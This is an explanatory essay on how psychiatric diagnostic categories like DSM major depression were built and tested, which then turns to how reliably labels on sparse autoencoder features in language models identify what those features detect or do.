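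Psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis had already started on a remedy. In 1972 they published explicit rules for diagnosing a number of disorders, so that researchers in different places could assemble similar groups of patients. Robert Spitzer later produced a second set of research rules, then led the work on the third edition of the manual, DSM-III, which came out in 1980. It replaced loose descriptions with checklists, and its developers tested in the field whether different clinicians using the same checklist reached the same diagnosis.

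To get agreement, they needed criteria that any clinician could check, and this sometimes meant choosing an exact number that had no scientific basis. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness for schizophrenia. Hyman points out that no evidence favoured six months, and the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-10, later required only one. Still, American psychiatrists stopped diagnosing schizophrenia in short illnesses, and the gap between the two countries disappeared. A limit of five or eight months might have closed the gap just as well, so the new agreement was not evidence that a disease begins at six months.

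DSM-III gave people who had the symptoms of schizophrenia for less than six months a separate diagnosis, "schizophreniform disorder". Hyman's 2015 essay *Psychiatric diagnosis* describes it as a filler category that the manual's writers invented and then treated as an independent disorder. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, instead trace it to a 1970 paper by Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two members of the St. Louis group, who argued that schizophrenia with a good outcome was a different illness and not a mild form of the same one. Both accounts may be right, since evidence that two groups differ in outcome would not establish six months as the dividing line.

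Even judged only on whether clinicians agreed, the checklists were a partial success. Kendell and Jablensky credit them with a dramatic improvement, at least in research that used structured interviews. But Fried (2015), in *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, reports that the field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, found only "questionable" reliability for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in the manual. Even when clinicians using the same checklist agree, a different checklist may pick out different patients. Hyman cites a comparison of the fourth edition, DSM-IV, with ICD-10 on disorders for which both were meant to pick out the same patients. Because of small, unintended differences in wording, the two agreed in 83% of cases for a depressive episode, 64% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 35% for post-traumatic stress disorder.

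### How the categories hardened

Hyman recalls that, outside their own current projects, most researchers understood DSM-IV as a provisional tool to use until the science improved. The institutions around them gave them little chance to act on this view. NIMH grant review panels almost always required DSM criteria, and journal editors and referees generally did too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the manual as the profession's consensus on which conditions a new drug could treat. Reviewers often judged even animal studies by how closely the animals' condition resembled a DSM disorder, although the criteria rely mostly on symptoms that patients have to report in words. Trainees memorised the criteria for their examinations, and insurers based payments on them.

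Each of these demands made sense on its own, since funders want studies they can compare and regulators need some definition of the condition a drug is for. Together they made the categories hard to correct, an effect Hyman calls an "epistemic prison". To find out that a category is wrong, researchers usually have to select or describe patients in some other way, and those studies had the most trouble getting funded and published. In the 1990s NIMH paid for several expensive searches for genes behind mental disorders, but many of the research groups had funds to record only what they needed for a DSM diagnosis. When negative results came in, they had little other information by which to regroup their patients. Hyman accepts that the genetic methods of the time were too weak anyway, so fuller records might not have rescued the work.

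Kendell and Jablensky separate three demands that funders and editors made of researchers at once. The first was to define their subjects explicitly, which all science requires. The second was to define them by symptoms, which suits a drug trial but may not suit a study of causes, where a single symptom or a laboratory measurement could be a better guide. The third was to use the official definition. Kendell and Jablensky think this last demand is rarely justified when nobody has shown the category to be valid, because researchers mostly discover the faults of a standard definition by trying others.

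While DSM-III was in preparation, psychiatrists disagreed sharply about whether to split large groups, such as the anxiety disorders, into many narrow ones. No discovery settled the disagreement, and Hyman believes it faded because people got used to the names, though this would be hard to prove.

The case of schizophrenia's cognitive symptoms is easier to document. By the late 1990s drugs could reduce hallucinations and delusions, yet many patients remained seriously disabled. Researchers had traced much of this disability to problems with thinking, especially working memory, which the existing drugs did little to help. Hyman, then at NIMH, found it odd that drug companies were not working on the problem, since they had useful scientific leads. One obstacle was that DSM-IV, whose criteria came from older ideas of the illness, did not mention cognitive symptoms, and the FDA held that it could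 not on its own accept them as a target for drug approval. NIMH, the FDA, academics and the industry had to hold a series of meetings to create a way around this.

Nobody involved doubted that the cognitive symptoms existed or did harm. But a checklist written to help clinicians agree on who had schizophrenia had come to determine what counted as part of the disorder. This delayed the work, although the meetings did lead to recognition of the symptoms as a target for treatment.

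The manual contained warnings against this. The introduction to DSM-IV states that "there is no assumption" that each disorder is a discrete entity with absolute boundaries. A 2000 revision cautioned that listing a condition such as pathological gambling does not mean it meets legal or other nonmedical standards for a mental disease. Hyman judges that such statements, "if read at all, provide little protection". In his example, people with a gambling problem may welcome the diagnosis because it brings treatment and reduces blame. A prosecutor may dispute that it excuses anything, and an insurance company may dispute that it deserves payment. But neither side is likely to ask whether pathological gamblers form a distinct class, or whether their trouble is the same as that of compulsive shoppers.

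Hyman had no measurements of how readers respond to printed cautions, so this is an experienced official's judgement, but it is plausible because a caveat doesn't help with the decisions people use the manual for. An insurer has to decide whether a claimant has the disorder, and the form has no place to record that the boundary is uncertain. Kendell and Jablensky think that an official list with precise, complicated definitions encourages reification, whatever caveats its introduction contains.

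### The arithmetic of major depression

Major depression shows how much variety a precise definition can contain. *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* sets out the nine symptoms in DSM-5:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a rise or fall in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
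8. poor concentration or indecision
9. repeated thoughts of death or suicide

A patient needs at least five of these over the same two weeks, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Without this last rule, the number of ways to have five, six, seven, eight or nine of the symptoms would be

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256.

Twenty-nine of these combinations include neither core symptom, since there are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways to choose at least five of the other seven symptoms. Subtracting them leaves 227 ways to qualify, the figure that *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* gives.

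Two patients who each have five of the nine symptoms on the list must share at least one, but they may share only one. Suppose one patient has a depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while another has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a day, feels guilty, cannot concentrate and thinks about death. They get the same diagnosis, although the only item they share is the one for sleep problems, which covers both insomnia and sleeping too much.

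Counting the two directions of items three, four and five separately raises the number of combinations from 227 to 945. Researchers found 170 of the 227 combinations in a group of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients. Fried cites a study of 3,703 people with major depression that distinguished symptoms even more finely. It found 1,030 profiles, with an average of 3.6 people each, and even the most common profile accounted for only 1.8% of the patients.

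Depression could still be a single illness despite this variety, because one cause can produce very different symptoms. In the nineteenth century doctors described "general paresis", a disorder with a very mixed set of mental and neurological symptoms. Early in the twentieth, researchers traced these symptoms to syphilis when they found the bacteria that cause it in the brains of people who had died of the disorder. That success encouraged psychiatrists to expect similar discoveries for other disorders, and by 1912 a German psychiatrist was already complaining that it had "nourished the illusion" that another would soon follow. The arithmetic does show that two patients diagnosed with depression need not resemble each other. We need evidence from outside the checklist to tell whether something else unites them.

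### What happened when researchers tested the diagnoses

Robins and Guze had said in 1970 what such evidence should be. Their paper proposed five phases for establishing that a diagnosis is valid:

1. clinical description, meaning the symptoms together with facts such as the patients' typical age
2. laboratory studies
3. delimitation from other disorders
4. follow-up, to see whether patients keep the same diagnosis and have similar outcomes
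5. family studies, to see whether the disorder runs in families

They expected to use each phase to correct the others. If patients with one diagnosis turned out to have very different outcomes, researchers would revise the description. But *The DSM validation method and its decision points* recounts that nobody applied this procedure systematically in developing DSM-III, which greatly increased the number of diagnoses. The new diagnoses therefore became official before they had been tested.

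In the same year as DSM-III, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler turned the phases into a list of eight validators, which are kinds of evidence other than the defining symptoms. Four concern the time before the illness: family history, earlier personality, demographic factors and triggering events. One is evidence from the time of diagnosis, such as psychological tests. The other three are whether the diagnosis stays the same over time, other follow-up results, and response to treatment. The American Psychiatric Association now uses a modified version of the list to judge proposals for changing the manual.

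Kendler acknowledged that validators can conflict, and that people must then decide which matters more. For example, according to Kendell and Jablensky, the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well, largely because it requires patients to have already been ill for a long time, while a much broader definition picks out a condition that is more strongly inherited. Researchers who relied on follow-up studies would therefore choose a different definition from those who relied on family studies.

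Kendell and Jablensky also found a flaw in the reasoning behind the tests. Robins and Guze took a higher rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as a strong sign that it was a valid entity. But a trait that varies continuously, such as height, can also run in families, so a diagnosis could pass this test without having any natural boundary.

Most diagnoses did not pass even the original tests. DSM-III's introduction had predicted that researchers would have biological markers for most diagnoses by the next edition, but Fried notes that more than three decades later not one biological test was ready for DSM-5. Diagnoses also changed at follow-up. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* describes patients whose diagnosis moves from brief recurrent depression to major depression and then to bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Treatment response, one of Kendler's additions, separated the disorders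 poorly. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (Phillips, Frances and colleagues, 2012) quotes leaders of the DSM-5 revision, who observed that one class of antidepressant works for a wide range of anxiety, mood and eating disorders.

Delimitation failed most visibly. About 45% of people with a diagnosis meet the criteria for more than one, according to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. DSM-III had partly hidden this overlap by barring clinicians from diagnosing a disorder that was "due to" another one. In practice, clinicians often could not tell whether, say, a patient's depression or anxiety came first. When the association dropped the rule in 1987, the true extent of the overlap became clear. Hyman thinks the overlap cannot be explained entirely by people having two illnesses or by one illness leading to another, because it is greatest among closely related diagnoses,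 as one would expect if the manual had cut single conditions into pieces. He also sees a problem for treatment. Drug companies test their products mostly on patients with one "pure" disorder, who in some areas may be an atypical minority. When a large trial of depression treatments enrolled a more realistic group, the treatments worked less well for the many patients who were also anxious.

Other patients fit no definition and receive a diagnosis of "not otherwise specified". In Hyman's review, these approached a majority of diagnoses among eating disorders, personality disorders and the autism spectrum.

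Family and genetic studies confirmed part of what Robins and Guze predicted. A sibling of someone with schizophrenia has about nine times the usual risk of developing it, or 9% compared with 1%. For autism, the risk is about 25 times the usual one. Such figures would be very hard to explain if a committee had simply made these disorders up. But relatives do not reliably inherit the same diagnosis. In one Scottish family, researchers linked a rearranged piece of chromosome to schizophrenia and named two genes in it "Disrupted in Schizophrenia 1 and 2". The rearrangement also occurred in relatives with recurrent major depression or schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychotic and mood symptoms. Later studies linked variations in the first gene to bipolar disorder and autism, but it is still named after the diagnosis its discoverers happened to be studying.

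Larger studies found the same overlap. Hyman's 2015 essay reports that schizophrenia shares about 70% of its common genetic variants with bipolar disorder and about 20% with autism. Fried gives a genetic correlation of 0.43 between major depression and schizophrenia, and 0.32 between major depression and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A correlation of 0 would mean the genetic influences were unrelated, and 1 would mean they were the same. *Grouping Diagnoses of Mental Disorders by Their Common Risk Factors* (2011) describes a study by Kendler and colleagues in which four genetic factors each contributed to a cluster of DSM-IV disorders. Two disorders can share causes and still be distinct, just as lung cancer and heart disease are different diseases even though smoking contributes to both. But the overlap does rule out the simplest version of the hope behind DSM-III, in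 which every diagnosis would have its own genes.

The psychologist Paul Meehl had proposed a more direct test of whether a disorder is a category or a matter of degree. His methods, known as taxometrics, are based on how signs of a disorder vary together. Suppose a population contains two groups, and people in one group tend to score higher on three signs. Within either group the signs are nearly unrelated, but where the groups are mixed, a person who is high on one sign will tend to be high on the others. A researcher can therefore sort everyone by the first sign, cut the sorted list into slices, and measure how strongly the other two signs are correlated in each slice. If there are two groups, the correlation should be strongest in the slice where they are about equally mixed and weak at both ends. If people differ only by degree, no slice should stand out like this.

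Fried reports that taxometric and other statistical evidence does not support treating depression as a distinct category. Healthy and depressed people do not form separate clusters, and people with fewer than five symptoms are often as impaired as those who qualify for a diagnosis. Hyman finds that the evidence also favours treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism, ADHD and the personality disorders as matters of degree. The evidence is less clear for the psychoses. Kendell and Jablensky mention statistical studies that separated schizophrenia from other syndromes, or found distinct clusters for mania, depression and acute schizophrenia. In 2003 they warned that the absence of natural boundaries was itself an assumption, because few researchers had done the right kind of study.

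The committees behind DSM-IV and DSM-5 made little use of Meehl's methods. One reason is that a taxometric result leaves most of a clinician's questions open, since knowing that a category is real may not tell them what causes it or how to treat it. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* suggests that people trained to start from the traditional diagnoses may also have found it too radical to let the categories emerge from the data, as Meehl wanted.

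### Criteria that indicate a disorder and criteria that constitute it

When a diagnosis performs this badly, the checklist may be a poor detector of a real disorder, or the disorder may not exist. Kendler (2017), in *DSM disorders and their criteria*, argues that psychiatrists often fail to distinguish these possibilities because they confuse the checklist with the disorder. He separates criteria that constitute a disorder from criteria that index it. If the criteria constitute major depression, having it means only meeting them. If they index it, they are fallible signs of an underlying condition, as a fever is a sign of infection, and that condition remains a hypothesis.

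Kendler defends the indexing view, partly from history. DSM-III drew its criteria from a larger pool of possible symptoms, and for major depression, symptoms it left out perform about as well as those it included. Later committees revised the criteria to improve them, which makes sense only if the criteria can be right or wrong about the disorder. If the list defined the disorder, a new list would define a new disorder rather than describe the old one better. The constitutive view also implies that the criteria can never misdiagnose anyone, which Kendler finds implausible.

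He gives several reasons why psychiatrists drifted towards the constitutive view anyway. The criteria are official and the profession has invested heavily in them. More importantly, psychiatrists know of no disease process or decisive physical sign that could show the checklist is wrong about a particular patient. A cardiologist whose patient has chest pain can look for damage to the heart muscle, but a psychiatrist who doubts that a patient meeting five criteria is really depressed has no comparable evidence to look for and has to rely on the checklist. The FDA's first response on schizophrenia had much the same effect, since a symptom missing from the list could not count as part of the illness.

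A fair objection is that a young science may need its criteria both to identify a disorder and to help define it. Early thermometers measured temperature and also helped to settle what temperature was, and physicists improved the instrument and the concept together. Thermometers became trustworthy because people kept checking them against other things, so one can accept the objection and still follow Kendler's main advice to treat the present criteria as tentative.

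### What the repairs have achieved

NIMH's own alternative is the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, which it began developing around 2010. RDoC sets the diagnoses aside and starts from broad functions, such as responses to threat, responses to reward, and cognition. Researchers can study each function at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-reports. For example, they might group people whose amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, reacts unusually strongly, whatever their diagnoses.

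The clearest result is that NIMH stopped using DSM diagnoses as the basis for grant applications, which gave American researchers the freedom that Hyman had found missing in the 1990s. They now have to describe in detail whom they recruited, whereas a DSM label was once enough. But Hyman notes that NIMH did not present RDoC as a replacement for the manual, and that in 2015 many other funders and journals still insisted on DSM or ICD criteria. Some critics think RDoC keeps the most doubtful part of the old approach. Nesse and Stein object that it still rests on the hope of basing most diagnoses on biological markers, after three decades of negative results. Fried sees NIMH's concentration on biology as a further sign of the belief that each disorder has an essence in the brain.

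A second project, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), starts from symptoms. Its researchers study which symptoms and traits tend to occur together and arrange them in a hierarchy, from narrow dimensions up to broad ones. A patient gets a position on each dimension instead of DSM's yes or no. In *Problem-sustaining patterns*, Voerman, Strijbos and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms of reification in psychiatry. Dimensions should help with two of them: the belief that a separate disease lies behind each diagnosis, and the belief that a person either has a disorder or doesn't. The third is mistaking a construct in a model for the actual mechanism in a particular patient, which is as easy to do with a score on a dimension as with a diagnosis. Kendell and Jablensky had likewise expected that, if dimensions replaced the categories, people would have to ask how many dimensions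 there are and whether they are valid.

Research on individual symptoms departs further from the manual. Kendler's indexing view still allows that a hidden disorder produces the symptoms, as the measles virus produces a rash. Fried argues that depression may have no single disease behind it and that its symptoms may keep one another going. Insomnia, for example, can cause fatigue, which can make it hard to concentrate. If so, symptoms should differ in their causes and effects, and studies have found that they do. The end of a romance and chronic stress tend to produce different sets of symptoms, and some symptoms impair daily life more than others. A depression score therefore loses useful information by adding up symptoms as if they were interchangeable. Fried does not show that every case of depression works like this, and a network of symptoms could itself have biological causes.

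None of these projects had displaced the DSM by 2026. *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, published in April of that year, describes it as the most widely used and influential system of psychiatric classification. The projects have changed how some researchers select and describe people far more than they have changed clinical practice. They also have not found the missing mechanisms. Voerman and colleagues take the recent evidence to suggest that few if any of the standard syndromes will ever have a single, well-defined dysfunction behind them.

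### The case for keeping the diagnoses

The manual has survived partly because clinicians need it. Most diagnoses fail Kendell and Jablensky's standard of validity, but the two still defend many of them as invaluable for their utility. A diagnosis has utility if it tells a clinician something worthwhile about the likely course of an illness or its treatment, or if it leads to testable ideas about causes. For example, a psychiatrist who diagnoses schizophrenia can draw on a century of experience with similar patients, including trials of the available drugs.

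Kendell and Jablensky hold that a category is either valid or not, regardless of who uses it, while its utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. Schizophrenia is a useful concept for a psychiatrist but much less useful for a criminal lawyer or a geneticist studying psychosis. Bipolar disorder is useful on an emergency ward, where staff must decide who needs long-term medication, but less useful in a rehabilitation programme, where it may matter more which residents take their pills. They therefore want anyone who calls a diagnosis useful to say for whom and for what purpose. Spitzer had treated clinical utility and validity as the same thing, which allows a diagnosis to gain scientific authority because it is convenient.

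Their standard of validity is stricter than the one most of medicine uses, as they admit. High blood pressure, for example, has no natural boundary either. Hyman sets a lower standard and would call a definition valid if it captured a family of closely related disorders with similar underlying processes. He also grants that the diagnoses of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, autism, major depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder identify something that recurs across cultures and centuries. He objects to the sharp boundaries and the large number of subdivisions, but he does not regard schizophrenia as a fiction.

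Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, takes a similar position and explains it with a comparison to baseball umpires. One umpire says he calls balls and strikes as they are, another says he calls them as he sees them, and a third says there are none until he calls them. Phillips and colleagues report that Frances sides with the second. He holds that mental illness is real, but that the diagnoses are constructs that may not sort the illnesses correctly. He therefore rejects both the belief that every entry in the manual is a disease and the belief that mental illness is only a label.

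It also made Frances cautious about changing the manual. He had seen two small changes, new entries for Asperger's disorder and for a milder form of bipolar disorder, lead to far more diagnoses than the committee had intended, although both were added for good reasons. In the final part of the discussion, Phillips and colleagues report his view that nobody yet knew which changes would help science, and that new definitions could make older findings unusable. Hyman thought that doing nothing was also risky, because the existing categories would go on shaping the research that was supposed to correct them. But he did not want to replace old guesses with new ones either, so he proposed leaving most of the criteria alone and rearranging the chapters. Phobias, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, would be grouped as disorders of fear. Researchers could then study the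 whole group without assuming that the boundaries between its disorders were real.

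## Whether a label identifies the feature it is attached to

A label may describe a feature accurately but fit a hundred others equally well, so someone who knows only the label can't tell which feature it refers to. The diagnosis of major depression is loose in a similar way. It covers 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people who have it may share only one symptom.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in a public collection of 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. The features come from two small open models, Pythia 70M and Google's Gemma 2 2B, and have only 235 different labels between them. "Plural nouns" alone names 101 features at 18 different places in the two models. In all, 82.1% of the features share their label with at least one other. (McCann's counts for the two models, 277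 and 470, add up to 747. The one duplicate he mentions doesn't explain the gap, but the gap is too small to change the picture.)

### How far a label narrows down the feature

McCann measures the problem in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of candidates. To pick out one feature from 722, a person needs log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who has read it still needs log₂ n more bits to know which of them it refers to. Averaged over all the features, the information that the labels provide is

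log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

where N is the number of features, nₐ is the number that have label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. A label with only one feature adds nothing to the sum, because log₂ 1 = 0. "Plural nouns" adds (101/722) × 6.66, or about 0.93 bits. The whole sum comes to 2.85 bits, so the labels provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. Since 2 to the power 2.85 is about 7.2, a person who has read a label is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between seven equally likely features. The uncertainty is very uneven, though, because 129 of the 235 labels belong to a single feature.

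The collection exaggerates the problem because its features were not chosen at random. They come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a study that looked for the groups of features behind particular tasks, including subject-verb agreement. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), SAE research found agreement circuits of fewer than 250 parts in these same two models. A search for features that matter to agreement will find many that respond to plural nouns. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels in the collection concern singular and plural, and they cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the missing 2.85 bits. A random sample of 722 features would cover many more subjects and would probably repeat its labels much less.

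Two other things make the problem look smaller than it is. A full SAE list has tens of thousands or millions of features, so a small sample misses most pairs that share a label. McCann also counts two labels as different if their wording differs at all, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) don't match. He expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, because an explainer model is shown less of a feature's activity than these experts were, but he has not measured this. Those labels are also often longer, which should make exact repeats rarer. The 82% figure therefore describes only this collection, and the general rate is unknown.

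Some of the repetition is harmless. A model has to carry the information that a noun is plural from one layer to the next, so researchers who train a separate SAE at each layer should expect to find a plural-noun feature several times. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once, 60 occur in more than one layer. In other cases the shared label hides real differences, and a pipeline that keeps only the label loses the experts' notes describing them. Notes on some "plural nouns" features say that one fires in "algebra contexts", another in "multiple languages", and that others predict words like "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note containing a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

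A claim that a model chooses its verbs with "the plural-noun feature" could refer to any of the 101 plural-noun features. A careful researcher avoids this ambiguity by giving the feature's number and layer. The evidence then applies to that specific feature, and the label is only a rough guide to the feature's subject.

### Why a high detection score doesn't help

A detection score measures how well an evaluator can use a feature's label to tell passages on which the feature fires from random passages. Suppose one feature fires on coffee as a drink and another on coffee as a crop, and both have the label "coffee". The label scores well for both, because it fits the passages that activate either feature and random passages rarely mention coffee. The evaluator never has to tell the two features apart. McCann proves that, in the extreme case, two features with the same label that fire on exactly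 the same test passages must get the same score. The proof is trivial, and real features rarely match so exactly, but it shows that a high score can't establish which feature a label refers to.

He proposes a "discrimination score" that does test this:

1. Find the features that most often fire on the same text as the labelled one. These are its neighbours.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of passages. The labelled feature fires on one passage of the pair and the neighbour does not, and on the other passage it is the reverse.
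3. Give a judge model the label and ask how likely each passage is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the passage on which the labelled feature really fired.

With "coffee" as the label, the judge could only guess between the drink and the crop, so the label would score about 0.5. "Coffee as a drink" might score close to 1. McCann estimates that the test, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. He also suggests an alternative that needs no further judging: dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to about 0.009. This is crude, since anyone could avoid the penalty by rewording a label slightly. McCann has not run the discrimination score on any features, so his paper doesn't show how well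 ordinary labels would do.

### The coffee features of Llama 3.1

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did something similar by hand in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They tested whether Templeton and colleagues' results on features and steering would hold for an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each of its 32 layers, they used a published SAE with about 32,000 features and machine-written labels.

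In layer 18 they found five features whose labels mention coffee, among them "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each feature they chose ten words or phrases that specifically suited its label, then measured how strongly all five features fired on every list. The feature with the matching label fired most strongly on only two of the five lists, when chance would give one. A reader could not have guessed from the label that the wine-and-coffee feature fires mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including on "cup of poison", and not on "coffee" by itself. That firing pattern made the test unfair to this feature.

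Much of the replication succeeded. One of the five features, "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the closer a sentence was to the subject. Strengthening the feature made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it changed the model's description of a Brazilian product from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". Features for regret and sadness, for phrases like "would have", and for lists also behaved much as their labels suggested. Ronge and colleagues use Freiesleben's two conditions as their working standard, and these features at least begin to meet both.

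However, steering was fragile. At strength 1, a "tennis" feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model did not mention tennis until strength 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at strength 5 and tea at strength 6, and the grammar began to break down at strength 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird. The published examples are short completions generated with one fixed random seed, so a result like soccer may be due to chance. Even so, someone relying on the labels would not have predicted these results.

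In the coffin case, another feature, in layer 29, is labelled "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues weakened it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's effects are consistent with its firing, and only the label is wrong. A feature labelled "Morocco" likewise fires on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". The usual procedure could easily miss such mistakes, because coffee is a much more common subject than coffins, both in the passages given to the explainer and in the random passages used to test the label.

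Across all the layers, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose machine-written labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have exactly the same label, "references to coffee", yet they fire differently on the same text and have different effects when steered. Coffee is only one subject, so this doesn't show how often features that behave differently share a label. The researchers also found that a feature labeled as being about climate change fired on nearly 97% of all tokens.

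Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and present examples, so their results don't show how many labels are wrong. Their SAEs were also far smaller than the one that contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a cause for concern in safety-critical uses. That is a fair warning for anyone who trusts labels without checking them, but it matters less to a researcher who tests each feature before relying on it. Ronge and colleagues would like the field to worry less about what a feature represents and more about how reliably the output changes when researchers change the feature.

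### Reasoning or the wording of reasoning

The mistake in the coffee label is easy to see once someone has thought of coffins, but a mistake is harder to find when a concept and its usual wording nearly always occur together. Language models that solve problems step by step tend to write "wait", "let's" and "therefore", so a feature that fires on their reasoning may be responding only to these words.

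Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose firing differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of comparison to identify "reasoning features".

They first found the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of those tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features then fired noticeably more, depending on the combination, but this range includes small increases. In the 14 combinations in the main results, between 23% and 66% of the features had a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

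Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on features that did not respond to inserted words. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that made the feature fire at more than half its maximum, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the firing below a twentieth of the maximum. One example of the first kind is a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opens with "Okay, the biggest issue". They tested 248 features in this way, and none passed.

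They also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn features for the wording. Suppose that a model's activations on reasoning text have two parts, each of size 1. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", and always lies along the same direction. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from case to case and is spread over 100 directions, so it contributes only about 0.1 along each. An SAE is trained to minimize the squared error plus λ times the total strength of its features. When the directions are at right angles, the best solution reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.6, the cue survives at a strength of 0.7, and nearly all of the hundred small contributions disappear. The SAE would therefore have a feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the rest, even though the two parts were the same size. The calculation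 assumes that the SAE has already learned the right directions, but it should apply to any concept that takes many forms and has a few stock phrases.

The standard is very strict because the language model had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples. A feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly would probably have failed too. Ma and colleagues also tested only single features, and reasoning may be spread over many. The result is therefore strong evidence against calling any one of these features the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of reasoning. The paraphrases are the strongest evidence against the kind claim, since they show that a feature stops activating while the reasoning is still there. There was also little support for the use claim. Strengthening the three top-ranked features of one model left its scores on two difficult tests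 unchanged or lowered them, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues don't rely on this result, because making a model write "wait" more often could change its scores without affecting how it reasons.

### Texts whose concepts are known

People may disagree about whether a passage contains reasoning, which makes a "reasoning" feature hard to test. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by generating about 383,000 sentences from grammatical rules, so that each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, the two models in McCann's collection.

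Most of the features tracked at most one of the concepts, so a label naming that concept would have been accurate. But each concept was spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues built simple classifiers from a few features, accuracy kept improving noticeably until the classifiers had at least ten. Someone who had found "the past-tense feature" would therefore have found one of several, and the others might keep working after it was removed.

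Mueller and colleagues then chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its maximum strength. This changed the intended concept, but also unrelated ones. They divided the size of the intended change by the total size of the unrelated changes. For most SAEs the average was between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unrelated changes added up to three or four times the intended one, though spread over several concepts. A feature can therefore respond to a single concept and still influence several others. They also cite earlier research in which the features that detect a concept in the input were different from those that control it in the output. A label based on when a feature fires would then direct an engineer who wants to control the output to the wrong feature.

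Mueller and colleagues produced these effects by steering far outside the normal range on simple artificial sentences, and measured them with probes on the final layer rather than by reading what the model wrote. For the use claim, the effects are more a reason to be careful about inferring what a feature does from its label than a measurement of what features do in ordinary operation. Probes trained for a particular concept also identified it much better than SAE features did, so SAEs have little advantage when people already know what they are looking for.

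### What random networks reveal about the scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether labels would score worse if a model had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had another model label the features as usual. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. Scores fell to roughly chance only when they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

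That last comparison suggests why the random models did so well. In a network with random weights, the string "54" still starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the layers still process it consistently. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "54" and the label will be accurate. But the network has not learned to do anything, so the feature has no learned role, and the use claim is false even though the activation claim is true.

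Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the usual scores had missed. Features of the random models mostly fired on one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens. They object to treating a high average score as proof that the features reflect something the model learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

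Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained models but made part of each SAE random. These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones. Their labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. Picking out a topic with a single feature worked 69% of the time, compared with 72%, and a test of editing facts gave 0.73, compared with 0.72. In the fact-editing test, researchers try to change one of the model's answers without changing a related one. For example, they try to change the country it gives for Paris to Japan while keeping French as the language spoken there.

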